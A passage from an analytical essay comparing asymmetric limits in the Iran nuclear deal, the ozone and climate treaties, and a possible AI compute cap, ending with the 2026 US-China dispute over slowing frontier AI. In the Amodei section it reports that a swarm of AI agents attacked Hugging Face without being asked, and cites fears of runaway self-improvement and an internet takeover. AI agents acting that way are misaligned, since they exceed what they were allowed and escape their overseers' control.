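4. If it failed, the sanctions returned automatically.

Baruch had wanted to abolish the veto over atomic penalties. The negotiators of 2015 kept the veto but reversed its effect so that it protected the penalties, and neither Iran nor its supporters on the Council could stop snapback once a party had started it. Iran had no comparable way to restore lost trade, and using its own remedy gave the other parties grounds to start snapback.

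Britain, France and Germany started the procedure for restoring UN sanctions in August 2025. The right to restore them was due to expire with the resolution on 18 October. Russia and China proposed extending the resolution to 18 April 2026, in a draft reproduced by Jewish Virtual Library, but the Council did not adopt it. UN sanctions returned in late September.

Under the resolution, using snapback also cancelled the October end date. Iran, Russia and China called the procedure invalid and held that the resolution had expired on schedule. In the European view, Iran lost its promised exit from the Council's agenda three weeks before it was due.

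### Expiry and withdrawal as causes of failure

The critics' main prediction was never tested, because Iran broke the limits long before they were due to expire. The cap on centrifuge numbers was to lift in January 2026 and the cap on enrichment in January 2031. Nobody can say whether Iran would have waited for those dates and then moved towards a bomb, or settled for an ordinary civil programme.

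The American withdrawal provides clearer evidence. The United States, the leading state, left while Iran was within the deal's main limits, and Iran lost most of its compensation. European governments wanted to preserve the deal, but their companies could not trade normally with Iran without risking American penalties. This is the commitment problem from the trailing state's side, and a permanent deal would have been just as exposed to it.

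Iran is still responsible for how it responded. It built a stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, far above what power reactors need, when it could have exceeded the limits slightly to gain leverage. In June 2025 the IAEA's board also found that Iran had broken its ordinary inspection duties by failing to explain nuclear material at undeclared sites. Those duties came from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and did not depend on American sanctions relief.

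The end dates nevertheless affected how the leading states behaved. They gave Trump a reason to leave the deal, and they gave the Europeans a reason to use snapback, the power to restore UN sanctions, in 2025 before it expired. An end date can reassure the trailing state but unsettle the leaders, who may prefer to use a power before they lose it.

### The war and the talks of 2026

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and the heaviest fighting subsided in April. Slattery, Landay and Banco (2026), in *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say*, reported that American agencies estimated Iran would need about a year to build a complete weapon. Their estimate before the 2025 attacks was nine months.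 The strikes therefore seem to have added about three months, though the estimate is very uncertain without inspections.

In January 2026, when the deal would have let Iran expand enrichment, Iran was apparently not enriching uranium. But the IAEA could no longer verify the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent that Iran had held before the strikes, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. If the stock is intact, enriching it further could yield enough material for about ten bombs. In September 2026 the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

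The length of the limits is again an issue in the talks. In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war. American officials said it would require Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium and would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). Iran would again depend on a waiver that a president could withdraw. Latin Times' *U.S. and Iran Reportedly Weigh Memorandum That Would Freeze Enrichment* (2026) described a possible halt to enrichment for 15 to 20 years. A halt would be stricter than the 2015 deal's 15-year cap on the enrichment level and would last at least as long.

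The American position since then is unclear. *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran* (Weiss, 2026) cited a Saudi channel's report on 9 November that Washington would accept enrichment to 3.67 per cent, the 2015 level. Less than two weeks later, the same channel reported that Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its stock and not resume enrichment. Both reports relied on unnamed sources.

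Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, asked in November what use an agreement would be "if it is violated two months later and war resumes", according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*. He said that fighting had resumed 15 days after the June agreement. He was asking whether the stronger party would keep its word, and no choice of end date can settle that. Iran has offered to negotiate over its stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, one of its few remaining means of pressure, but refuses to send it abroad.

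Any new deal would also rest on weaker consent than the old one. In 2015 the main pressure on Iran was economic, but it is now negotiating after two rounds of air strikes and under an American naval blockade. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has said that attacks on peaceful nuclear plants violate the principles of the UN Charter, according to the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026). If Iran signed a treaty because of an unlawful threat of this kind, it could later argue under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention that the treaty was void. On 29 November Araghchi said there were no new developments in the talks worth mentioning, according to ANI's *Araghchi Stresses Iran Two-Day Proposal Still on the Table for US*.

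## Later deadlines and room to grow in the ozone and climate treaties

The Iran deal put temporary limits on a trailing state and none on the states ahead of it. The ozone and climate treaties did the reverse. Rich countries, which used most of the harmful chemicals and burned most of the fuel, had to cut first, while poorer countries had later deadlines or no limits at all. Every country has joined the ozone treaty, but the United States never ratified the first climate treaty with binding targets and has twice left the agreement that followed.

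### A ten-year delay with a ceiling

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet sunlight that harms living things. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, destroy ozone and persist for decades. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Industrial countries agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve it by the end of the century.

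If the treaty had frozen every country's CFC use, it would have preserved a very unequal pattern. Developed countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but used 88 per cent of its CFCs, according to *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger 2010). That works out at more than 20 times as much per person as in developing countries.

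The negotiators therefore gave developing countries room to catch up. Under the original text in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kg of the controlled chemicals per person could delay each control by ten years to meet its "basic domestic needs". Its use could rise during the delay, but only to 0.3 kg per person. The baseline for its later cuts would be its average use in 1995 to 1997 or 0.3 kg per person, whichever was lower.

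The ceiling left a great deal of room for growth. China and India together had about 2 billion people, so they could have used 600,000 tonnes a year, two-thirds of world production in the early 1970s. The base years also gave countries a reason to use more, because a country that increased its use before 1997 would start its cuts from a higher level.

### Why China and India stayed out until 1990

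China and India refused to join even on these terms. The 1987 text committed the parties to "facilitate" access to substitutes and subsidies, but it specified no amount and created no fund. By 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India had four, and both governments expected demand for refrigerators to grow quickly. They argued that rich countries had caused the damage and should pay all the extra costs of repairing it.

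India also feared that it would become dependent on foreign companies. Some of the first substitutes were due to be phased out within a few decades, so Indian firms might have to buy new technology twice from the same suppliers. About two-thirds of India's users were small or informal businesses, which the government did not know how to find, let alone convert to the substitutes. Pfluger describes a fear of "green imperialism", in which rich countries would impose environmental rules for their own economic or political gain.

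The two countries had more bargaining power than most trailing states in this history because the rich countries needed them in the treaty. Their future growth could have cancelled much of the benefit of everyone else's cuts. By contrast, most non-nuclear states in 1968 had no bomb programme to bargain with.

The parties met their main demands in London in June 1990. Industrial countries would end their use of CFCs by 2000 instead of halving it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990). They would also provide up to $240 million over three years to help developing countries, with the United States contributing a quarter. Only $160 million was firm, the figure the Multilateral Fund still gives for the period. The rest depended on more developing countries joining. China announced during the meeting that it would join, and India's environment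 minister, Maneka Gandhi, said the next day that she would urge her government to do the same. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The London amendment also protected developing countries if the money failed to arrive. The amended text, published by the Ozone Secretariat, states that their ability to meet their obligations "will depend upon" financial help and the transfer of technology. A developing country that has taken all practicable steps but cannot comply because of inadequate help may notify the secretariat. The parties must then consider its case at their next meeting, and until then nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against it. If the parties cannot agree, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others, so rich countries cannot outvote the recipients on whether the help was adequate.

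This arrangement largely solved the commitment problem for the trailing states, because their duties depended on the payments for as long as the treaty lasted. The non-nuclear states had no such remedy when the nuclear powers delayed disarmament.

Consent was still not entirely free. The protocol restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, and Pfluger concludes that India ratified to obtain the payments and to avoid these sanctions. But the restrictions were also meant to stop companies from moving production to a country that had not joined. India was probably better off than it would have been with no treaty and no threat to its trade, because it gained a healthier ozone layer and help with the costs of conversion.

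### What the fund pays for

The Multilateral Fund began work in 1991. It pays the incremental cost of complying, which is the cost a country would not have had without the treaty. If a factory needs $2 million of new equipment to stop using CFCs and saves $500,000 in running costs, the incremental cost is $1.5 million. The fund has also trained technicians and customs officers and set up government offices to run the national programmes. Its governing committee has equal numbers of members from developed and developing countries.

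By 2025 donors had pledged $5.14 billion to the Multilateral Fund, which had paid out $3.90 billion, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. The money supported projects in 144 countries and helped them phase out the production and use of about 510,000 tonnes of chemicals, weighted by the damage each does to ozone. That comes to less than $8,000 per tonne, which made the bargain cheap for the donors.

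Developing countries were due to stop using CFCs in 2010. VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026) reports that the treaty has phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. In at least one serious breach, emissions of one CFC rose for several years after factories everywhere should have stopped making it. Scientists reported the rise in 2018 and traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions later fell. Because the gas spreads through the atmosphere, monitoring stations could detect the breach without an inspector finding the right factory.

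### Later baselines under the Kigali Amendment

Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to reduce HFCs too. They set two schedules for developing countries. Ten countries have the later one: Bahrain, India, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The table shows the main schedule for developed countries, though a few have slightly different terms.

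| | Developed countries | Most developing countries | Ten countries on the later schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years used for the HFC baseline | 2011 to 2013 | 2020 to 2022 | 2024 to 2026 |
| First limit | 10% cut in 2019 | Freeze in 2024 | Freeze in 2028 |
| Next step | 40% cut in 2024 | 10% cut in 2029 | 10% cut in 2032 |
| Final level | 15% of baseline from 2036 | 20% of baseline from 2045 | 15% of baseline from 2047 |

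Under the freeze, a developing country's limit on HFCs is its yearly use in the base period plus 65 per cent of its baseline for HCFCs, an older group of chemicals that it is phasing out. If it used 100 units of HFCs a year in the base period and had an HCFC baseline of 60, its limit is 139. The freeze therefore leaves it room to use more HFCs as it replaces old equipment.

Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are on the later schedule even though they are rich. The argument for giving them more time was that there were fewer good alternatives for air conditioning in very hot countries. This makes some sense as a technical exception, but it shows that a category created for poor countries can include rich ones with a strong negotiating position.

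Almost all parties have met their first targets, and world production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). In developing countries the fall began in 2023, the year after most of them finished setting their baselines. Some importers may have stocked up while higher use still raised their country's allowance, though the timing alone does not prove it.

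By late 2026, 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. Iran, Iraq and Qatar had not, even though it gave them extra time.

Funding is now a greater difficulty. The parties agreed on a budget of $695 million for the fund in 2027 to 2029, of which only $360 million is new money. The protocol's advisory panel had estimated a need of $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion, according to the Ozone Secretariat, so the budget covers 41 to 58 per cent of that. The shortage may be less severe than this suggests, because the fund has been slow to spend the money it already had. Unspent money and other carried-over contributions make up $429 million of the $965 million budget for 2024 to 2026, according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026). But if a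 lack of funds delays conversions, developing countries can invoke the London clause, which now also covers HFCs.

### Kyoto and the countries without limits

The UN climate convention of 1992 adopted the principle that countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities" and named the countries with the heavier duties. Annex I listed the industrial countries of the time and the former communist states of Europe. Annex II listed the richer members of that group, which also had to provide finance. China and India were on neither list, and the convention set no level of income or emissions at which a country would move onto one. South Korea stayed off the lists even after it joined the OECD, the main organisation of rich market economies. Singapore and Qatar also stayed off as they became richer than most of the listed countries.

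In the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997, the Annex I countries accepted binding limits for 2008 to 2012 that averaged about 5 per cent below 1990 emissions. The European Union would cut by 8 per cent, the United States by 7 and Japan by 6, while Russia could return to its 1990 level and Australia could go 8 per cent above it.

This was grandfathering among the rich countries. The United States had emitted about 20 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person in 1990 and promised a 7 per cent cut, so it could keep emitting about 18.6 tonnes, while Europe, which had emitted about 10 tonnes and promised 8 per cent, could keep only about 9.2. The base year also mattered, as the choice of which ships to count had mattered in 1921. By 1997 Russia's emissions had fallen by about a third because its economy had collapsed, so it received a large surplus that it could sell to other countries. Europe also benefited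 from the closure of East German industry and Britain's switch from coal to gas.

The United States objected to the exemption for developing countries. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. It opposed any treaty that would limit the emissions of Annex I countries without requiring specific commitments from developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. President Bill Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol but never submitted it for ratification, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

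In 1995 the parties had agreed that the first round would add no new duties for developing countries, because rich countries had caused most of the problem. The senators were therefore asking to reopen a settled point. But events supported their warning that the treaty would achieve little without limits on large developing countries. China never had a Kyoto limit, and its annual fossil-fuel emissions of carbon dioxide rose from about 3.5 billion tonnes in 1997 to around 12 billion in recent years. It passed the United States in about 2006 and now emits more than twice as much in total, though considerably less per person.

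China was classed as a developing country under both the Montreal and Kyoto Protocols, so that status alone cannot explain their different results. Montreal gives developing countries a later deadline, while Kyoto gave them none. A Kyoto deadline for China ten years after the one for developed countries would not have changed much, since most of the growth in China's emissions came before 2018. A ceiling per person, like Montreal's 0.3 kg for CFCs, would have had more effect, but China and India would almost certainly have refused one unless it was very high.

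### Targets that each country sets for itself

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country, rich or poor, must submit a target of its own choosing and revise it every five years, but has no legal duty to meet it. Letting countries choose their targets resolved the dispute over lists because no government had to accept a limit set by others, but it also removed any assurance that the targets would add up to enough. By the 2025 climate conference, most countries had submitted their third round late and the total effort still fell short of the agreement's goals, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025).

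The finance arrangements still follow the lists. In 2009 developed countries set a goal of providing $100 billion a year to developing countries by 2020. The parties still disagree about whether donors had reached it by 2022, partly because they have never agreed on what counts as climate finance, according to the convention's secretariat (UNFCCC, 2025). In 2024 the developed countries committed to at least $300 billion a year by 2035. Payments by countries such as China remain voluntary, and India rejected the sum as far too small, according to tv3.lt's *Patvirtino sunkiai suderėtą susitarimą dėl klimato kaitos*. However, China now pays 20 per cent of the secretariat's core budget, as Devex's *Special edition* reported.

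The new climate goal for a single year is about 58 times everything donors have pledged to the Multilateral Fund since 1991. It is also harder to enforce because it does not assign a share to each donor, while the Multilateral Fund has an agreed method for costing each project and a new budget every three years. At the conference in Antalya in November 2026, governments adopted a timetable for reviewing finance but no new sum, according to Libnanews' *COP31*. Pledges there to the Adaptation Fund, which helps developing countries cope with climate damage, came to $50.2 million, a sixth of its annual target. Yeni Şafak's *COP31 pledges to Adaptation Fund reach only $50.2 million* reported that the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Italy and Australia pledged nothing.

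American participation has been erratic. The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026. That month President Donald Trump also ordered a withdrawal from the 1992 convention. But the United States remains in the Kigali Amendment, which it ratified in 2022 with the support of American companies that make substitutes for HFCs. A leading state is more likely to keep to a limit when its own industry profits from the alternative. The prospect of such profits is also why India worried about who would own the substitutes.

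### Whether past use earns a larger share

Philosophers have debated whether countries that emitted more in the past have any right to emit more in the future. Luc Bovens defends such a right in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights* (2011). John Locke held that people can come to own land by working on it, provided that they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Bovens applies similar reasoning to the atmosphere. When its capacity to absorb carbon dioxide seemed unlimited, the countries that used it took nothing from anyone else. They built power stations, roads and cities that depended on continued use. Now that the capacity is scarce, they have to cut back, but in his view it would be unfair to ignore the investments they made in good faith.

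Locke's condition that enough be left for others limits this defence. Once the atmosphere cannot safely absorb more, a country that keeps a large share no longer meets that condition. It is also harder to claim good faith for anything built after 1992, when governments acknowledged the danger. At most, the early users have a claim to time to replace what they built.

Carl Knight defends a more modest version in *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering* (2014), in which past emissions are one consideration alongside basic needs and historical responsibility. His argument is about welfare. Suppose one person's home and job depend on emitting 20 tonnes a year and another's on 4. If both receive only 4 tonnes, the first may not be able to heat the house or get to work, while the second can carry on. If both start with no allowance, an extra tonne can therefore do more good for the high emitter.

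This argument depends on how quickly people can adapt. Once the first person has insulated the house and bought an electric car, the case for a larger allowance is much weaker. The argument also risks rewarding countries for making themselves dependent. A tonne that provides light and refrigeration to someone without electricity may be worth far more than any tonne in a rich country, so Knight needs the separate protection for basic needs.

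Simon Caney objects to grandfathering in *Justice and the Distribution of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2009) because it favours those who have already emitted most and leaves less for people who need energy to escape poverty. In *Just Emissions* (2012), he also argues against dividing emissions in isolation from other goods, since emissions matter only as one way of getting things people need, such as warmth, transport and food. A fair share of emissions therefore depends on what else a person has, including clean energy, so the argument also counts against giving everyone an equal share.

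Caney's view is the most complete of the three, but it would be hard for negotiators to apply. Governments would need to agree on a fair distribution of wealth in general, which they are much less likely to do than to agree on a limit for one gas.

The best-known compromise is contraction and convergence, which the Global Commons Institute, a British campaign group, developed in the 1990s. The world's total emissions fall each year, and each country's share moves from its present level to its share of the world's population by a fixed date. If e is a country's share of emissions at the start, p its share of population and T the number of years until convergence, its share after t years is

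(1 − t/T) × e + (t/T) × p

Suppose a rich country has 20 per cent of the people and 60 per cent of the emissions, and a poor country has the rest. They agree to halve total emissions and converge on equal emissions per person over 20 years.

| Year | Total | Rich country's share | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| 10 | 75 | 40% | 30 | 45 |
| 20 | 50 | 20% | 10 | 40 |

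The poor country can increase its emissions at first and then has to cut them. The rich country's allowance per person starts at six times the poor country's and ends equal to it. How fair this is depends largely on the convergence date, because a late date lets the rich country keep most of its advantage for decades. The formula also ignores past emissions and differences in need, such as a cold climate. If it uses current populations, it gives more to countries whose populations grow, so its supporters usually propose fixing the population figures at some year.

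Bovens's and Knight's arguments are more persuasive as reasons for a gradual reduction than for a permanently larger share, since investments wear out and people adapt. The original ozone bargain is consistent with this. Every country was to end at or near zero use of CFCs, so the parties never had to justify unequal final levels. The Kigali Amendment, by contrast, lets countries keep 15 or 20 per cent of their own baselines, so those with higher baselines per person will keep higher allowances per person indefinitely.

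### What would carry over to a cap on AI compute

Several features of these treaties would work for a cap on the computing power used to train AI. Trailing states could have a later deadline and a ceiling instead of an exemption, and their duties could depend on the leaders delivering the promised help. The parties would need to choose past base years, or developers would buy chips to raise their allowances. They would also need a rule for moving a state to stricter duties as it grew, which the 1992 climate lists lacked.

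The periods would have to be much shorter for AI. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a ten-year delay would last about 17 times as long as the lead. He also cites a frontier data centre that took around four months to build. A trailing state could use up its permitted growth before the leaders had finished their first review.

A leader willing to be generous about refrigerators would also see a much greater risk in letting a rival catch up in AI, because more computing power might improve the rival's weapons, cyberattacks and intelligence. If India emits more carbon dioxide, it gains factories and electricity but little direct power over the United States. American senators did worry about industrial competition from China, but nobody expected a country to win a war because its emissions allowance was higher.

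Harm from AI may also build up differently from ozone depletion and warming. Those depend on the total that all countries release over many years, so a small user can delay its cuts without ruining the result. But if one sufficiently powerful AI system could cause a catastrophe, a single late-comer that exceeded the safe level could cause one, so room to grow is safe only below that level, wherever it lies.

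The ozone case also differs from AI in that CFCs had good substitutes. The Multilateral Fund could pay for a refrigerator that worked about as well without them, so a developing country lost very little by switching. No known technology offers the military and economic value of frontier AI without its dangers. Leading states could let others use their systems, but those countries would then depend on a supplier that could cut them off, which is a more serious form of the dependence India feared in 1990.

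These treaties also treated trailing states mainly as poor countries whose claims rested on need and past inequality. That description would fit most states without a frontier AI developer, and money or access might be fair compensation for them. China can pay for its own data centres, and it would object to a permanent disadvantage against a military rival. Equal shares of computing power per person would not settle this. They would give China about four times the American allowance, which the United States would never accept, and give a small state too little to train a frontier model. Shares based on population make more sense for the computing power used in hospitals, schools and businesses, where need grows with population.

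## The 2026 dispute over slowing frontier AI

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called on AI developers to slow down without giving up the American lead over China. Within days, Chinese state media denounced his plan as a way to hold China back, and American politicians warned that slowing down would let China win. Both complaints depend on how far ahead the United States is, and estimates range from two months to two years.

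### How far behind China is

Most estimates from 2026 put China's best models two to seven months behind American ones. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* gives two to three months, down from an earlier 12 to 14. American experts in Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race* estimate about six months or less, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives six to seven months. President Donald Trump claimed a much larger lead in late September, saying that the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people said two years, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

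Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* reports assessments that open Chinese models trail the best closed American ones by three to six months, and a broader estimate of about seven months from the research group Epoch AI. Carlos Perez, a security specialist, told the site that China also has models it has not released. American companies hold models back too, so the true gap may be smaller or larger.

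*US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Stanford University's AI Index for an overall difference of 2.7 per cent between the test scores of the top American and Chinese models. A small difference in test scores is hard to interpret. If one model solves 97 per cent of a set of tasks and another solves 94.3 per cent, the second fails nearly twice as often.

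The gap in computing power is much larger. The United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in Epoch AI's 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers, and China had about 15 per cent. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports that Anthropic, which argues for export controls, cites an analysis that puts Huawei's total AI computing capacity at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Those figures compare two chip companies rather than two countries, and Chinese developers also use American chips that are smuggled in or housed in foreign data centres. Most other countries have almost no AI computing power. Researchers at the University of Oxford found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI.

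Chinese developers stay close to American developers despite having fewer chips, partly because they can train models on the outputs of American models, a practice known as distillation, and adopt methods that American developers have already shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind, so it shortens their lag by about seven months.

### A slowdown no longer than the lead

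Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, which he thought could outrun developers' ability to control it. And that summer a swarm of agents built by his competitor OpenAI had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. He proposed three steps:

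1. Each developer gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

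Coordinated pacing would not strictly be a freeze, because developers would go on training new models, but it would preserve the American lead just as deliberately. Amodei wrote that it would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". In a passage quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, he called for keeping the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible". Under the resulting rule, as Bauschard (2026) summarises it in *The Race to What?*, the democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei also wanted the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, protect its models from theft and act against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps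 to pace AI development*.

The rule leaves little time if the lead is short. Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. If China kept going at full speed, a lead of six or seven months would provide only that much extra time, and Asia Society's estimate would allow even less. The plan therefore depends on the restrictions on China to lengthen the lead enough for the slowdown to last as long as he wanted. A New Indian Express columnist complains in *Who gets to set AI's speed?* that the essay never resolves the tension between slowing down and widening the lead.

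ChinaTalk argues that slowing down would set the United States back less than this suggests. If American developers held back each new model for six months, Chinese developers would lose six months of models to learn from. Each advance in capability also requires several times more computing power, so American developers could give up a large share of their computing power and lose relatively little of their lead. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power to shrink that lead but probably not eliminate it. If that is right, Americans have less reason to fear losing, but China could object more strongly, because it would slow down without having agreed to anything.

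For the third step, Amodei described four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, which he thought unlikely. One level was a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he modelled on the missile agreements of the 1970s. The columnist objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre looks the same from outside whether its AI is training a successor or answering users' questions.

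The essay offered China little compensation. The columnist counts three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. China would benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe, but so would the United States. In 1922, by contrast, Japan accepted a smaller fleet in exchange for a freeze on American and British bases in the Pacific.

### Support from the industry

In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers had signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier", which said that industry, government and society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). The employees asked for the ability to slow down, whereas Amodei wanted companies to start slowing down.

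Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon supported Amodei's proposal, Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Altman also promised to admit outside evaluators.

These men run companies that are ahead, so they have a commercial reason to welcome a common limit on the pace of development. Anthropic was also preparing to go public at an expected valuation of more than two trillion dollars. In an earlier paper, it had argued that democracies should secure a "commanding lead" by 2028 through tighter controls on chips and distillation. All this gave Chinese readers good reason to ask whom the terms would favour, though it doesn't show that Amodei was wrong about the danger.

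### The replies from China

The Chinese Foreign Ministry's response was milder than those in the state newspapers. On 14 September its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He wanted all parties to work together. The Commerce Ministry said that the United States was pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry", but it was responding to a separate American accusation that Chinese companies were maliciously distilling American models.

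An editorial in the state-owned China Daily objected to the procedure. It called the executives' statements a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and compared their plan to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* also quotes it as saying that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global". But the editorial supported talks with the United States on risks that neither country could manage alone.

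A Global Times editorial was harsher, calling Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to curb China's AI development and exclude China from global governance, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*. The editorial argued that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. In Qi's article three days later, the telecom analyst Ma Jihua said that American companies wanted others to slow down because they were finding it harder to stay ahead, and he predicted that no company would slow down. Alberto wrongly attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to President Xi Jinping.

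On the day of the China Daily editorial, a Chinese standards body published an updated AI safety framework, drafted under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. The framework noted a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", the process Amodei had warned about, and said that whether AI might evolve beyond human control "demands attention and vigilance". China therefore officially recognises much the same danger, and its newspapers object mainly to the terms of a slowdown. A dispute over terms is more promising than one over whether the danger exists, although recognising a risk does not commit China to slowing down.

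Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricted China's access to computing power. Her question has no good answer under Amodei's plan, because Chinese leaders cannot easily tell whether the restrictions are meant to make a slowdown possible or to keep China behind permanently.

### The objection from Washington

On 14 September, Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. He also said that "whoever wins AI wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought developers should answer for what they create, but wanted to stay ahead of China. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

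Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, called slowing down "unilateral disarmament", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. That fits a slowdown that China does not join, but Amodei had tried to limit his own slowdown by the size of the US lead. The objection is still serious because nobody knows exactly how large the lead is. If the government planned for a one-year lead and the true lead was three months, the United States could fall behind before it noticed.

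The description fits Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal even less well. On 23 September he introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development until safeguards were in place, and he had already called on Trump and Xi to negotiate an international pause. Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that people who fear losing to China misjudge its capabilities. The title refers to the late 1950s, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States.

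Some Americans also suspect that China wants limits on AI so that it can catch up. Trump came close to saying this after meeting Xi in September: "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot." He did not make clear whether "they" meant China or his domestic critics. The suspicion is reasonable if a deal would slow American developers while China kept building chip factories. It is less convincing if an agreement would stop both countries, since the United States would then keep its lead.

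### The same slowdown seen from both sides

Suppose the United States is seven months ahead of China. The table shows where the two countries would be a year later, with progress measured in months at the present speed and China starting at zero.

| Speed during the year | United States | China | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at full speed | 19 | 12 | United States by 7 |
| United States at half speed, China at full speed | 13 | 12 | United States by 1 |
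| United States stops, China at full speed | 7 | 12 | China by 5 |
| Both at half speed | 13 | 6 | United States by 7 |
| United States at half speed, China at a quarter | 13 | 3 | United States by 10 |
| Both stop | 7 | 0 | United States by 7 |

American critics expect the American lead to disappear because they assume that China will continue at full speed. Chinese critics expect it to last or grow because they assume that China will also have to slow down and will still lack chips. Americans in the 1980s argued about which superpower was ahead, but in this dispute both governments agree that the United States leads and disagree about who would really slow down.

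The two countries can also disagree about what would happen without a slowdown. According to Asia Society, China has been closing the gap quickly, so a mutual stop would take away its chance to catch up. But if Huawei's capacity falls from 4 to 2 per cent of Nvidia's, as Anthropic's source predicts, a mutual stop might protect China from falling further behind. Chinese officials have little reason to accept that argument from an American company that wants to keep the chip controls.

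The New Indian Express column criticises those controls using a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The players' choices depend on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and how unsure they are that the advantage exists. Depending on these values, both players pause, both race, both want to pause but fear the other won't, or the leader pauses while the trailing player sprints.

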